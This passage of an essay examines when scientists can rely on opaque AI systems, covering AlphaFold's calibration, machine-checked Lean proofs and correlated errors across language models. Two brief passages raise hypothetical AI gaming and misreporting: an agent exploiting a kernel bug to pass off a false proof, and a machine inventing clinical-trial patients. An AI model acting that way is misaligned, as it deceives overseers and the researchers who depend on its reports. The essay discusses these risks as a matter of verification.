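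The designers also built some geometry into the network. If amino acid A is 4 ångströms from B (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and B is 5 from C, then A cannot be 12 from C. Part of the network handles distances in groups of three, which pushes it towards distances that fit together. The designers also made sure that rotating the whole molecule would not change the predicted shape.

Many functions would fit the known proteins but fail on new ones. Good design partly addresses this underspecification by making the network less likely to learn one of those functions. Because the designers' knowledge is about what tends to work, it gives a biologist some reason to expect a good prediction for her protein, but she cannot learn from it whether hers is an exception.

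Andrews (2025) goes further in *The Immortal Science of ML* and argues that no learned model is free of theory. Theory shapes the choice of data, the design of the network, the errors that training penalises and the standard for success. Duede could accept this, because his complaint is that nobody knows the rules a model has learned, whatever theory people put into it.

Andrews also describes what can happen when researchers try to do without theory. Some biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells, then use software to compress the data into a flat picture and look for groups of cells. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter ran a calibration test on this technique, much like putting a thermometer in melting ice. They applied it to a simple shape they already knew, and the resulting picture obscured the shape and showed groupings that did not exist.

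### Instruments that have learned what to measure

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, keeps the comparison with instruments but argues that learning changes what an instrument is. Traditionally, an instrument supplied a value and scientists decided what to infer from it. A learned measurement instrument does part of the inference before anyone sees a value, because training has already determined which features of the data count. The training data are therefore part of the instrument, even though its users may never see them.

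Suppose two hospitals use nominally the same program to measure tumours, but the developers trained one copy on images from older scanners. One hospital reports a tumour as 18 millimetres across and the other reports it as 22. Each hospital gets its own result again when it repeats the measurement, so neither notices a problem. Checking both copies against tumours that surgeons have removed and measured would help, but only for tumours and scanners like those in the check.

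Žliobaitė also warns against reading too much into a single confidence figure. The figure may combine ordinary noise, a poor model and an unfamiliar kind of case, and each needs a different response. More data may help with noise, but a doctor who learns that the case is unfamiliar should probably stop using the program for it.

It is also not always clear who is responsible for the instrument. Computer scientists often develop models for medical images, which doctors then adopt without full access to the training data or a systematic account of how the models fail. Žliobaitė says this blurs the line between instruments and agents, since the instrument does work that scientists used to do. But she does not think the instrument thereby becomes an agent, and she holds that people remain responsible for endorsing its results.

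### Computational reliabilism

Treating opaque computers as instruments requires an account of when their outputs justify belief. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) propose one called computational reliabilism. They adapt Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. On their version, if someone believes a claim because of a reliable computer simulation, the belief is justified even though nobody could survey every step of the computation.

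Since people cannot establish the simulation's reliability by going through the steps, Durán and Formanek look for evidence outside the computation. They name four sources:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares the results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers see whether differently built models give the same result. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individuals and one that divided the population into local groups.
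- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Methods that have worked well tend to survive, and failures teach programmers what to avoid.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Goldman's theory does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek accept this for the simulation itself, but they require reasons to think the four sources are reliable. A simulation that needs random numbers, for instance, is no use if the program that generates them is faulty. This creates a chain of reliable processes, and they say they cannot answer the question of where it ends. This is Hardwig's problem in a new form, though it is easier here because a chain of checks can end in something people can observe, such as whether a patient recovered.

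The account fits learned models less well than simulations, because there may be no equation that a learned model is supposed to solve. Verification can then show only that the software runs as designed, so more depends on validation. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* objects that researchers cannot validate AlphaFold's predictions for unknown structures in the standard way, since they have no measurements to compare them with. But every instrument is useful mainly for things people have not yet measured. Validation on measured cases can support an instrument's readings of new cases if the two are sufficiently similar, and whether they are is again the difficulty that Duede raised.

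In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the account to learned models and sorts the evidence for reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, including accuracy. The second is how well the model fits established scientific concepts and theories. The third is how communities of researchers test, debate and accept or reject it.

Durán uses a notorious example to show why accuracy is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate people with criminal convictions, or wanted by the police, from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it would rank the one from the convicted or wanted group higher about 95 per cent of the time. Durán mistakenly treats this figure as the share of photographs classified correctly. When Wu and Zhang shuffled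 the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

Durán denies that this justified calling anyone a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network was not connected to any body of knowledge about them. The difference it found might have had nothing to do with crime. For example, a smile detector would do well if the people without convictions happened to smile more often in their pictures.

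Even if faces and convictions were really linked, a classifier's verdict that someone is a criminal would be unreliable in ordinary use, where most people have no convictions. Suppose a classifier is right about 95 per cent of people with convictions and 95 per cent of people without them, and someone applies it to 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have convictions. It correctly flags 950 people and wrongly flags 4,950 others, so only about 16 per cent of those it flags have convictions.

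Critics may ask whether Durán's account is still a form of reliabilism. If a face classifier tended to give true verdicts wherever people used it, a strict reliabilist would have to say that its verdicts justified belief, even without a theory of crime. The best answer is that a connection to established knowledge is evidence about whether accuracy will last. Durán says that reliability is a tendency to get things right, which a track record alone does not establish.

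He also accepts that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to those of local doctors. The disagreement shows that hospitals there could not assume Watson's American record would hold for them, though it does not prove that Watson was wrong.

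### Being wrong about one patient

Even when a system is generally reliable, a particular belief based on it could too easily be false. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) discuss a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, and the prediction is true. But AI systems sometimes malfunction, the doctor cannot check the output, and a great deal depends on it. They argue that the doctor is therefore lucky to be right and does not know that the prediction is true.

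Suppose the system is right about 99 patients in 100 but reports a low risk whenever a certain test result is missing. A clerk nearly forgets to enter one patient's result but remembers, and the system correctly reports a low risk. The doctor's belief is true and comes from a reliable system, but the doctor would have believed the same thing if the clerk had forgotten and the patient had been in danger.

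A broken thermometer can mislead a doctor too, but she can feel the patient's forehead or use another thermometer, while she may have no independent way to estimate the risk of cancer. This is a good reason to say that she lacks knowledge in some cases, but not a reason to ignore the model's prediction, because a 99 per cent chance of being right may still be the best guide she has.

In his article on errors, Durán considers a related objection from Humphreys, who argues that a single error, if serious enough, can show that a system is unreliable even if it hardly changes the error rate. The Ariane 5 rocket is an example. It used software from the slower Ariane 4 that had worked on every earlier flight, but in 1996 the rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because its horizontal velocity was too large for the software's number format.

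Durán replies that a single random failure may be bad luck. If the same serious error occurs when people run the program again under similar conditions, it is probably systematic, and they should look for what was wrong with their evidence of reliability. Sometimes the evidence applied only under certain conditions, as when developers tested a face recognition system on uncovered faces and people then began to wear masks. Sometimes a relevant check was missing. For example, a system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman as misusing drugs because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name.

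Rerunning many learned models is little help, because a fixed model with no random element always gives the same output for the same input. It is more useful to state the conditions under which the evidence of reliability applies, as makers of ordinary instruments do. The Ariane 5 engineers needed to know the range of speeds for which the old software was safe, and they could have checked that before the launch.

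### AlphaFold as the test case

AlphaFold2 is a good test of the instrument proposal because its task is narrow and people have other ways to find the answer. Ortmann used it to argue that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting it. Zakharova's trilemma about scientific knowledge is also about AlphaFold2. For both Ortmann and Zakharova, much depends on how well people have established AlphaFold2's reliability.

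The main early evidence came from CASP14, a competition in 2020 in which teams predicted the shapes of proteins that experimenters had determined but not yet published. Independent assessors then compared the predictions with the experimental results. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported that AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

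A blind test like this is stronger evidence than a score on data the developers held back themselves, because in a blind test the developers cannot tune the model to the answers or report only their best attempt. But it covers only proteins whose structures experimenters had determined. Proteins whose structures are hard to determine by experiment may be different, and biologists need predictions most for those.

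AlphaFold2 gives each amino acid in the chain a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the amino acid's predicted surroundings would match an experimental structure. Scores above 90 count as very high and scores below 50 as very low. Jumper and colleagues compared the scores with measured accuracy, on the same scale, for 10,795 protein chains. On average the two matched closely. For example, chains with a score of 90 had a measured accuracy of about 89. But the correlation was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect, so individual chains could be noticeably more or less accurate than their scores indicated.

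These scores partly answer the objection about single cases. A biologist can see that one part of her protein scored 95 and another 40, so she does not have to treat both predictions as equally good. A low score can also be informative, since it often marks a stretch that has no fixed shape. But the score measures confidence in local accuracy, and a prediction can get each half of a protein right and still get the angle between them wrong. AlphaFold2 separately estimates that kind of error, and users have to check that estimate too.

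AlphaFold's predictions can be wrong even when their confidence scores are high. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) compared predictions directly with experimental data. Many matched closely, but even some predictions with very high confidence had distorted shapes or misplaced parts. AlphaFold2 also does not account for other molecules that bind to a protein and may change its shape. *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching* (Chakravarty and Porter, 2022) tested it on proteins that switch between two shapes and found that it usually predicted only one, often with moderate or high confidence.

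Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that more than three million researchers had used AlphaFold, but they do not all rely on it in the same way. A crystallographer may use a prediction as a first guess when working out a structure from X-ray measurements. If the guess is badly wrong, it will not fit the measurements, so she needs only modest confidence in it at the start.

Drug researchers often use a predicted structure without checking it. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* describes projects in which software designs molecules to fit a shape that AlphaFold predicted, and chemists then test the most promising molecules in the laboratory, but not the shape itself. A molecule that works is some evidence for the prediction, but if none works, the prediction or the design software may have been wrong. These researchers depend much more on AlphaFold's calibration than the crystallographer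 does.

AlphaFold2 does well as an instrument, although nobody knows the rules by which it gets from a protein's sequence to its shape. Independent assessors have tested it blind, it gives fairly well calibrated estimates of its own error, and researchers have identified several conditions in which it fails. They found many of those conditions by trial, as early astronomers did with their telescopes. This record applies only to AlphaFold2. AlphaFold3, released in 2024, can predict how proteins combine with other molecules, and its accuracy on that task needs separate tests.

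### Systems that argue for their answers

AlphaFold is used to answer a question somebody else has chosen, and its answer is always of the same kind. Suppose instead that a biologist gives a research system the genome of a dangerous bacterium. The system decides that the important question is how the bacterium survives a certain antibiotic. It reports that one protein is responsible and gives three reasons. When she objects that a resistant strain lacks this protein, it replies that the strain must use another mechanism.

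It is unclear what calibrating this system would mean. Biologists could test it on problems they have already solved, but it may have had access to the solutions, and success would be weak evidence of how well it would handle a question nobody has asked before. An answer can also go wrong in more ways than an instrument reading can. A report might address an unimportant question or omit a better explanation even if every sentence in it is true.

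A nurse can weigh a thermometer's reading against her other evidence, but when the research system replies to the biologist's objection, it may change how she weighs her own evidence. If the system argues as persuasively for false conclusions as for true ones, she has no reason to believe it just because it answered her objection.

She can still judge the argument as she would a colleague's. *Critical Engagement* recommends that doctors do something similar, assessing the reasons an AI model gives and revising their own judgments accordingly, much as they do in conversation with people. This treats the model as an informant, whose reasons matter, and it works only as far as the doctors can assess those reasons.

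The same system can be an instrument in one use and an informant in another. Suppose a researcher uses a language model to sort 50,000 abstracts into studies of humans and studies of animals. She reads a random 500 herself and finds that the model sorted 480 correctly. She can use it as an instrument that is right about 96 per cent of the time on abstracts like these, without asking whether it understands them. If she asks the same model which treatment to test next, and accepts its recommendation because of the reasons it gives, she is using it as an informant, and its accuracy at sorting abstracts is almost no guide to whether she should believe it.

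People too can serve as both instruments and informants. The physicists in the charm experiment tested the people who scanned their film as they would test a detector, but they could also have asked a scanner why he had marked a particular track.

The researcher may not notice when she starts using the model as an informant rather than an instrument. If she doubts the label on one abstract, she can ask the model to explain it, and the explanation may be fluent. But her check of 500 abstracts measured the accuracy of the labels, not of the explanations. If the explanations for wrong labels are as convincing as those for right ones, she should read the abstract herself.

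## Proofs checked by machine that no human has understood

A persuasive argument can be unsound, so a model's fluent explanation is weak evidence for its answer. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing out a proof in full and having a simple program check each step, whether or not anybody finds the argument convincing. A proof can therefore be complete, public and correct even if nobody understands it, which makes mathematics the clearest test of whether people may rely on such results.

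### The four-colour theorem and Tymoczko's objection

Appel and Haken announced their proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. This map cannot contain a country with just three neighbours. If it did, one could merge that country into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the country in a colour that none of its three neighbours uses. The smallest five-colour map would also have to contain at least one of a set of more complicated arrangements of countries, and Appel and Haken used a computer to show that it could not contain any of them.

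Other mathematicians could follow this strategy, but nobody could work through the month of computing. Tymoczko complained that this let experiment into mathematics, because mathematicians had until then been able to survey a proof, going through it until they saw that the conclusion followed. With this proof, they knew only that a machine had run and printed a certain result.

Paul Teller replied in "Computer Proof" (1980) that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof, so a computer just gives them another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that the empirical element was nothing new, because anyone who accepts a long hand calculation assumes that whoever did it made no mistake.

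Mathematicians make mistakes that can go unnoticed for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it eleven years later. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how Vladimir Voevodsky discovered, years after publication, that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. The error had survived because readers seldom check the hard technical parts of a trusted author's work.

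Tymoczko was right that belief in the four-color theorem rests partly on trust that the computer worked correctly, but "experiment" is a misleading word for this. Computers have located more than ten trillion of the points that the Riemann hypothesis is about and found every one where the hypothesis predicts. That evidence is experimental because it leaves open whether the next point is an exception. Appel and Haken's computer went through every case on their list, so the only doubt was whether it had done so correctly.

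That was a fair doubt in 1976, because the program was written for a single task and an error in it might have gone unnoticed. The same difficulty arose with the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof combined 250 pages with three gigabytes of computation. Fukui reports that after years of work the referees called themselves "99% certain" but could not check all the computations. Mathematicians addressed both problems with general-purpose proof checkers. Georges Gonthier completed a fully checked version of the four-colour proof in 2005, and Hales's project completed one for the Kepler conjecture in 2014.

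### How a proof checker works

Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, needs three things to check a theorem: a formal statement, a proof object and a small program called the kernel. Suppose someone wants to prove that adding 2 to an even number always gives an even number. The statement takes two lines:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
def AddTwo : Prop := ∀ n, IsEven n → IsEven (n + 2)
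```

The line that begins "def IsEven" defines n as even if n equals 2 times k for some k. The other line is the claim that for every n, if n is even, so is n + 2. Lean accepts both lines as meaningful, but the claim has not yet been proved.

A person or an AI system then writes a proof, and Lean expands it into a proof object, which records every step of the reasoning. For the theorem that n + 2 is even whenever n is even, the proof object takes any number n and a number k such that n = 2k. It returns k + 1, along with the calculation that n + 2 = 2k + 2 = 2(k + 1).

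The kernel checks this record against the statement, confirming that the recipe assumes only what the statement allows, that each step follows from a definition or a rule of logic, and that the result is the one the statement requires. It checks the calculation in terms of n and k rather than trying particular numbers, so one check covers every even number. If the recipe returned k + 2 instead, the kernel would get 2k + 4 rather than the required 2k + 2 and reject the proof.

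Longer proofs only need many more of these comparisons. The kernel checks a proof the same way however it was found, so the software that helps to write it can be complicated or unreliable. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that a writer who is stuck can put "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on. A single command reveals the gap by listing every assumption on which a theorem depends.

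### What people still have to trust

People who accept a machine-checked proof still have to trust the proof checker's kernel, the definitions, and the match between the formal statement and the theorem they care about.

Kernels can contain bugs, and in 2026 AI systems became good at finding them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that some people feared an AI agent might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof, though he has never seen one do so unless somebody asked it to. People usually guard against this by running several checkers written by different programmers, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and proved that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities used con-leche on the Riemann proof, so Claude had helped write both the proof and one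 of the programs that checked it.

The result does not rest on self-checking alone. Lean's official kernel had checked the proof about con-leche, and that kernel and several independent checkers also accepted the Riemann proof. A false theorem would have had to get past all of them. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), two risks remain: the proof about con-leche assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and the software that turns the checker into a running program could contain errors. To reduce that last risk, Breitner made a second version in another programming language.

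Definitions are a more common source of error. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A line of code states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could have proved it, so someone would have noticed the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the definition of "even" above required only that n equal some k, every number would be even, and the kernel would accept a theorem about adding 2 that had nothing to do with even numbers.

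Sometimes the formal statement is sound but is not the theorem the paper advertises. Of the results OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard that the paper had been "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem had been verified.

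The Riemann proof is much more trustworthy, because experts had written and vetted the formal statement before the proof existed. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers s where the sum does not converge. It states that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every s where the function equals zero has real part ½.

Even this statement once had a potential flaw. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the definition gave it one that nobody had chosen. If that value had been 0, it alone would have made the formal hypothesis false. According to Fukui, other mathematicians showed that it is about −0.98, and the statement now excludes s = 1 anyway.

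People who still distrust the definition of the zeta function can look at a different consequence of the proof. Andrew Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal, connected it to inequalities about whole numbers that are equivalent to the hypothesis. In the one due to Jeffrey Lagarias, σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n,

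σ(n) ≤ H + eᴴ ln H.

For n = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, and the right-hand side is about 12.8. This statement leaves very little room for errors in its definitions.

### How far people understand the proofs of 2026

Some machine-checked proofs are of theorems people already understood. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude wrote a formal proof of that theorem in about eleven days in August 2026. The proof has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Specialists had understood a proof since the 1990s, when Andrew Wiles found one and repaired it with Richard Taylor, so Claude's version mostly made the result more certain.

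People can also come to understand a proof that an AI produced. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by October human experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

The classification of finite simple groups is an intermediate case. A finite group is a finite collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube, and all finite groups are built from the simple ones. The human proof that mathematicians have found every type of finite simple group runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Fukui, it is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee ever read all of it. In 1983 mathematicians announced that the proof was complete, but one part was missing until 2004.

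Buzzard reports on the Xena blog that by mid-November 2026 a company called Axiom had announced a computer-checked version. Its system had proved the statement as formalized in an AI-generated library of Lean code. Different people understand different parts of the human argument, as Hardwig's physicists did with their experiment, but nobody needs to have followed the machine's code.

Here the statement is harder to trust than the proof. It rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to no regular family. He thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, because the theorem would be false if one were. It is weaker evidence that no definition is loose enough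 to let in extra groups, because a longer list makes it easier to prove that every simple group is on it.

Some subjects had no definitions in Lean at all. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Lean had no definition of a quantum field theory shortly after Claude finished its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so anyone proving a theorem about one in Lean had to write new definitions for other people to check.

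Nobody understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its author, Levent Alpöge, comes closest, because his four-page note explains which older method he hoped to adapt. But Fukui reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and that he credits Claude with the decisive choice. Landymore reports that Alpöge first joked that an ordinary written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, and later gave the figure as 60,000.

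Mathematicians started work on it at once. On November 25 a compact edition of 112,827 lines appeared, about 150 times shorter than the original. A reader who would need 24 years to get through the original would finish this edition in about eight weeks at the same pace. There is also a 265-page guide, but it reduces the central step to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Three mathematicians have proposed an open collaboration to produce a proof that people can read.

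People might come to understand why the hypothesis is true without understanding Claude's proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof without AI, and that other mathematicians are still working through it.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede deny that Claude's code is a proof, because they think a proof must be shareable, intelligible and a source of insight. One can accept that definition and still believe the theorem. Tymoczko asked whether mathematicians could be sure of a result they had not surveyed, and machine checking gives them good reason to be. De Toffoli and Duede ask a separate question, which is what mathematicians gain from such a result. They also observe that mathematicians' own proofs are often incomplete and contain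 small mistakes.

### Checking the work instead of the worker

On Hardwig's account, someone who accepts a colleague's result needs reasons to think the colleague is competent, careful and honest. Nobody needs such reasons about Claude to accept its machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude could have found the proof by insight or by trial and error, and it could have been wrong about many other things. Langley (2026) makes this point about software in *We have proof automation now*, arguing that once the statement to be proved is right, only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents, at least in theory.

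This worked against Fukui himself, a forensic psychiatrist who thought he had proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.) Instead of looking for an error, a reviewer advised him to formalise the argument in Lean. He had never used the language, so AI agents did most of the typing.

Lean verified large parts of the proof, but one step failed. The manuscript showed that a certain expression is not a perfect square as a formula, and assumed that its values could never be squares either. That does not follow, because t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, yet at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. Lean would accept the theorem only if the missing claim was added as a hypothesis, regardless of the author's reputation.

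The AI system therefore does not have to be an expert, an authority or a trustworthy colleague, because people can rely on the kernel to check its work. The kernel is an instrument more like a Geiger counter than AlphaFold. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, warns that machines built to check AI would be opaque too. The warning is fair for learned models that judge other learned models. Nobody can follow a kernel through 17 million lines either, but programmers can read the kernel itself and know which rules it applies.

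Heidari and Mohseni point out that mathematicians accepted the four-colour proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program, whereas an AI proof may have no strategy that any human understands. This greatly affects what people learn from the proof, but it hardly affects how confident they can be that the theorem is true, because the kernel would check a proof with a human strategy in the same way. Heidari and Mohseni count an AI proof like this as verified but not yet understood.

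Most people still have to trust someone else's report that the checks took place. Repeating them can take more than an ordinary computer, although Fukui writes that anyone with a computer can do it. When Buzzard tried to compile Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says that the present way of running outside checkers will not scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines. But anyone with the equipment can easily test a report that a program accepted a file. Dozens of people had compiled the Riemann proof within a day, so a false report would not have lasted long.

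### Empirical science has no proof checker

Proof checkers can also verify the deductions in empirical science. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) formalises, with Claude's help, a theorem that rules out certain symmetries in theories that would unify three of the forces of nature. Lean confirmed that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses and required every hypothesis to be explicit. Only observation can show whether nature satisfies them. Likewise, a valid proof that the Ariane 4 software worked at every speed that rocket could reach would not have prevented the failure of the faster Ariane 5, which reused the software.

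In medicine and the social sciences, the closest equivalent to a proof checker is an analysis that others can rerun on the same data. Fukui has tried this with official Japanese statistics, but he concedes that no machine can determine whether a measurement captured what it was supposed to. Suppose an AI system reports on a trial in which 300 of 500 patients recovered with a drug and 250 of 500 without it. Anyone can confirm that the recovery rates differ by ten percentage points and that chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one trial in 500. But if the doctors had given the drug mostly to younger patients, who recover more often anyway, the drug might do nothing even though every calculation was correct.

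Some empirical claims are much easier to check than to discover. If an AI system designed a new gas laser, a laboratory could build one and see whether the beam made a wall smoke. If it predicted that a compound would dissolve in alcohol, a chemist could test that in an afternoon. Such a test settles one case under one set of conditions, while a proof about even numbers covers every even number. Many important claims, such as those about what a drug does to people after twenty years, have no quick test.

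A test also depends on someone measuring carefully and reporting truthfully, as Hardwig asked of a colleague. If a machine ran a clinical trial, recorded the results and analysed them, other people could repeat the analysis perfectly and never discover that the machine had invented the patients.

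## How people who cannot check a machine's work can judge its reliability

A doctor who reads a machine's report of a clinical trial has to judge the machine, because no proof checker can tell her whether the report is true. Hardwig (1991) was pessimistic about such judgments even when the source is a person, calling a layman's trust in an expert "at least partially blind". Goldman (2001) replies in *Experts* that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have good reasons of his own to think that one expert's case is better than another's.

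Goldman imagines a novice who must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, as a juror does with rival witnesses. The novice might have five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, and some of this evidence is worth much less when the source is an AI system, though a track record is easier to collect.

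### Arguments the novice cannot follow

Many steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, Goldman's term for claims whose truth a novice cannot judge. The novice can still watch how the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and her rival leaves most unanswered, she probably knows more, which Goldman counts as indirect evidence for her conclusion. He is more doubtful about speed and polish as evidence, because a well-coached witness can have both.

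Plausible replies to objections are evidence that a speaker is right only if they are harder to find for someone who is wrong. Suppose a human expert finds a plausible reply to an objection 80 per cent of the time when she is right and 40 per cent of the time when she is wrong. Each such reply then doubles the odds that she is right. If a language model finds a plausible reply 95 per cent of the time in either case, its replies do not change the odds that it is right.

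A person's hesitation also helps others judge how reliable an answer is. In an interview that Schliesser quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao complains that AI tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately", whereas a mathematician can say that an answer is tentative.

A novice may learn more by looking for contradictions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a person can see this without knowing any arithmetic. A machine can be tested on a thousand such pairs, which few human experts would sit through.

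The check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues examined false claims that two models had both accepted. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of these shared errors, depending on the comparison. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a model is right, although a model that fails it must have made a mistake.

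### When several models agree

Goldman's example of worthless agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but the agreement of a thousand followers gives no more reason to believe a claim than the guru's word alone.

Suppose a source says "true" with probability 0.9 if a claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A listener who starts at even odds should be 82 per cent confident after hearing "true", because the report multiplies the odds by 4.5. If a second source with the same accuracy judges the claim independently and also says "true", confidence should rise to 95 per cent. If the second source only copies the first, confidence should stay at 82 per cent. If it copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, confidence should rise to 88 per cent. The second source's agreement raises confidence only if that source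 would have been more likely to disagree had the claim been false.

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may pick up the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

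*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found hints of shared errors in a small sample and lists flawed questions among the possible causes. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong on the same question. People also fall for the same tempting options, so it is useful to compare the models' errors with people's.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1 per cent of those. If the models had erred independently, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time.

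Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth between four and six.

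Some of the items are ambiguous, so the models may have shared a defensible reading that most annotators rejected. But on a different task with fixed right answers, the panel of nine was still worth only about two independent votes. The majority was right 91 per cent of the time when the models were unanimous and 63 per cent when they were not, so their agreement was some evidence that the answer was right, though far weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would have been.

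Newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 per cent), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Chen counted failures whether or not the wrong answers matched, so a user who compared the answers might have noticed some of these failures because the models disagreed.

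Shared errors depend on how often each model errs as well as on how correlated their errors are, so choosing more accurate models can reduce shared errors more than choosing models from different families. Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. Both would accept the same false claim 4 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, and 9.8 per cent of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. In one comparison, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which would reduce the 9.8 per cent to 8.2. Keeping the same family, with the correlation still at 0.36, but cutting each model's error rate to 15 per cent would reduce it to 6.8.

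A majority vote among models can be less reliable than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. But a client would have needed to know the models' records to pick out the best one.

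Goldman says another person's opinion adds evidence if that person reached it independently, or examined the original reasons and could have rejected them. By that standard, a laboratory measurement is usually a better check on a language model's claim than another model's answer.

### Who does the appraising

A novice can see from an expert's academic degrees and professional licences that other experts have approved of that person. Test scores serve a similar purpose for AI systems, but language models now grade many of the tests.

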